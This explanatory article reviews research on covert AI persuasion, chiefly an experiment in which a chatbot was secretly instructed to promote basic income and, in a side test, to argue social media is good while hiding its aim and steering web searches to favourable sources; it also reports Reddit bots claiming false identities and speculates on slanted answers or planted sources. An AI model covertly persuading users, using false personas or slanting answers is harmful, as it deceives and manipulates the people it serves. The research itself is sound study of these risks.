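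That result is less decisive than it sounds. For each standard deviation of extra predicted exposure, the estimated effect changed by −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038. An increase of 0.038 SD would more than double the average covert effect. Even the most exposed third had fewer than two persuasive conversations each, so the experiment can't show the effect of having twenty.

The small covert effect is unlikely to be due to unpersuasive models. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, an overt conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option. Most participants in the field experiment never used Claude Sonnet 5, but DeepSeek V3.2 was also persuasive in the survey experiment.

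### A side experiment on social media

A test on the same platform before the main experiment suggests that concealment was not the problem. In July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It argued to a random half of them that social media is good for mental health, while hiding its aim, and gave the others a balanced account.

The one-sided assistant moved attitudes 0.17 SD further towards its position than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, about 60 per cent of the original, and by nine weeks it had shrunk to 0.03 SD, which could be chance. The assistant hid its purpose here too, but this time it had a whole conversation on the subject rather than a passing remark. Its instructions were to use the strongest evidence for its side, say little about harms, and steer web searches towards favourable sources, so that even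 a user who looked something up would see mostly one side.

The subject was different, and the researchers had not registered the test in advance, so the 0.17 SD effect can't be compared precisely with the results for basic income. Still, the result shows that a chatbot can persuade people without revealing its aim if they are willing to discuss the subject. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second survey because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how long the basic income effects lasted.

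### What users noticed

Even this restrained assistant made a slightly worse impression. Compared with the control group, the covert group agreed more strongly that the platform was biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14).

Their trust in it was not detectably lower, and they sent about as many messages as other users. But they were being paid to use it, and paying customers who grew suspicious could leave.

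A more forceful assistant would probably annoy people more. The researchers took 437 opening messages where the covert assistant had mentioned basic income in its reply, and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A reward model, an AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the covert reply higher in 67 per cent of cases. These scores only predict users' reactions, but in the final survey people also rated the overt chat as much more biased than a neutral one.

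### Did opposing messages shrink the effect?

The experiment offers little support for the idea that opposing arguments from elsewhere cancelled out the chatbot's. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because there was little public debate about it. They did not record what participants heard about it elsewhere, so it is unknown whether people in the covert group came across any counterarguments.

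News that reached all the groups equally would not necessarily have closed the gap between them, as the Miami advertisements showed. The final survey also can't separate the effect of news from that of forgetting. Few openings and short arguments are better explanations because the researchers measured both.

The covert assistant was not powerful, even though it had no opponent. The overt conversations had no opponent either, yet one of them had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The result also complicates the prediction from Zaller's model that chatbots will have their largest effects on little-discussed subjects. The overt conversation fits that prediction, but the covert arguments fit it only if many users barely noticed them or did not accept them as reasons.

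### Getting people's attention

Several writers had already argued that AI persuaders have the skill to persuade people but struggle to get their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one.

Cost estimates support this. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for Zaller's first two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. Generating the chatbot's replies costs very little, so most of that money is presumably spent getting voters to talk to it.

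Some campaigns tried this in the 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. But few voters seem to want these conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied, or about two or three in every thousand of those targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

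Tadepalli also points to the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations, many other things affect an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

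In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. Experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the real world, and is moderately uncertain.

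The same article describes an apparent exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of the forum's users, partly because they claimed false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The members had come to hear objections, so the AI already had their attention. The exchanges were also public, so anyone could have answered the AI.

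### How often politics comes up

The best recent figures come from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day in November. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from April and May, but counts only conversations mainly about politics. For the previous election, Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* gives figures for all the company's products, including business use.

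| Source and period | Type of conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Election-related | Under 0.5%, rising to just over 1% before the vote |
| Free Systems, April and May 2026 | Mainly about politics | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
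| Anthropic, September 2026 | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, Election Day 2026 | Touching on politics | About 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day 2026 | About elections or voting | Over 5% |

About 0.7 per cent of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the midterms. Politics in general made up a larger share of conversations in three collections of chats with other models. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds political content in 3.3 and 3.9 per cent of conversations in two of them and 18.7 per cent in the third, which contains only conversations that users chose to share publicly. None of the three represents AI users as a whole.

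In the formula for the average shift, q is a share of people, so these low shares of conversations can mislead. Basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, but members of the group had about 65 conversations each, and 60 per cent of them encountered the topic at least once. If the mentions had been spread evenly, almost 90 per cent would have encountered it.

If every user had 80 conversations over eight weeks, and 0.51 per cent of all conversations were about elections and spread evenly across users, about a third of users would have at least one conversation about elections. The true share is probably lower, because some people talk about politics far more than others. The same calculation for requests for voting advice gives less than 1 per cent of users.

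### Close votes and more determined companies

Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Suppose a fifth of voters use one company's chatbot, and it persuades one in a hundred of them to support a ballot measure. That would raise the measure's support by 0.2 percentage points, enough to take it from 49.9 per cent to 50.1 and pass it. But although the experiment estimated an effect of 1 percentage point, the true effect could easily be zero, and the estimate came from people the researchers paid to keep talking. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, where people hold firmer views.

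A company could also go beyond the covert assistant's cautious instruction and train its model to persuade. Simon notes that in the 2025 British study, such training mattered more than model size. Training should strengthen the model's argument once a conversation is under way, but it won't make users bring up taxes. A company could have its model raise politics more often, but users and outside auditors would then be more likely to notice.

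It might do better to slant answers on many subjects slightly to the left or right. The chatbot would have far more chances to persuade than it does with a single policy, but auditors would also have more answers to check. Velez and colleagues think that drawing on biased sources could have larger effects too. Campaigns could attempt that without controlling the chatbot, by publishing material for it to find.

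### Voters who ask

Political use is growing, at least around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later, and estimates that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20 per cent. It also argues that even a small share of conversations can matter when the total is huge. Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6 per cent of what people saw in their feeds, but this did not convince critics that the platform had no influence on elections.

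Some voters also raise the subject themselves, as shoppers do when they ask a chatbot for a book. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. A chatbot with a hidden bias toward Bass or Raman could have promoted that candidate in its answer, without first having to bring up the election.

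Observers disagree about whether such voters are easy to influence. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be unusually engaged, and therefore hard to persuade. A reader commenting on Free Systems' article argues that people ask about things they are unsure of, so the answer may influence them more than information they did not seek. Both could be right, because a committed Democrat may not know which judge to vote for.

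Most users want information rather than a decision. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations in Free Systems' data ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. These voters have full conversations with the chatbot, often about contests that the news hardly covers. The covert assistant had no such conversations, so the basic income experiment does not show how far they would move these voters' choices.
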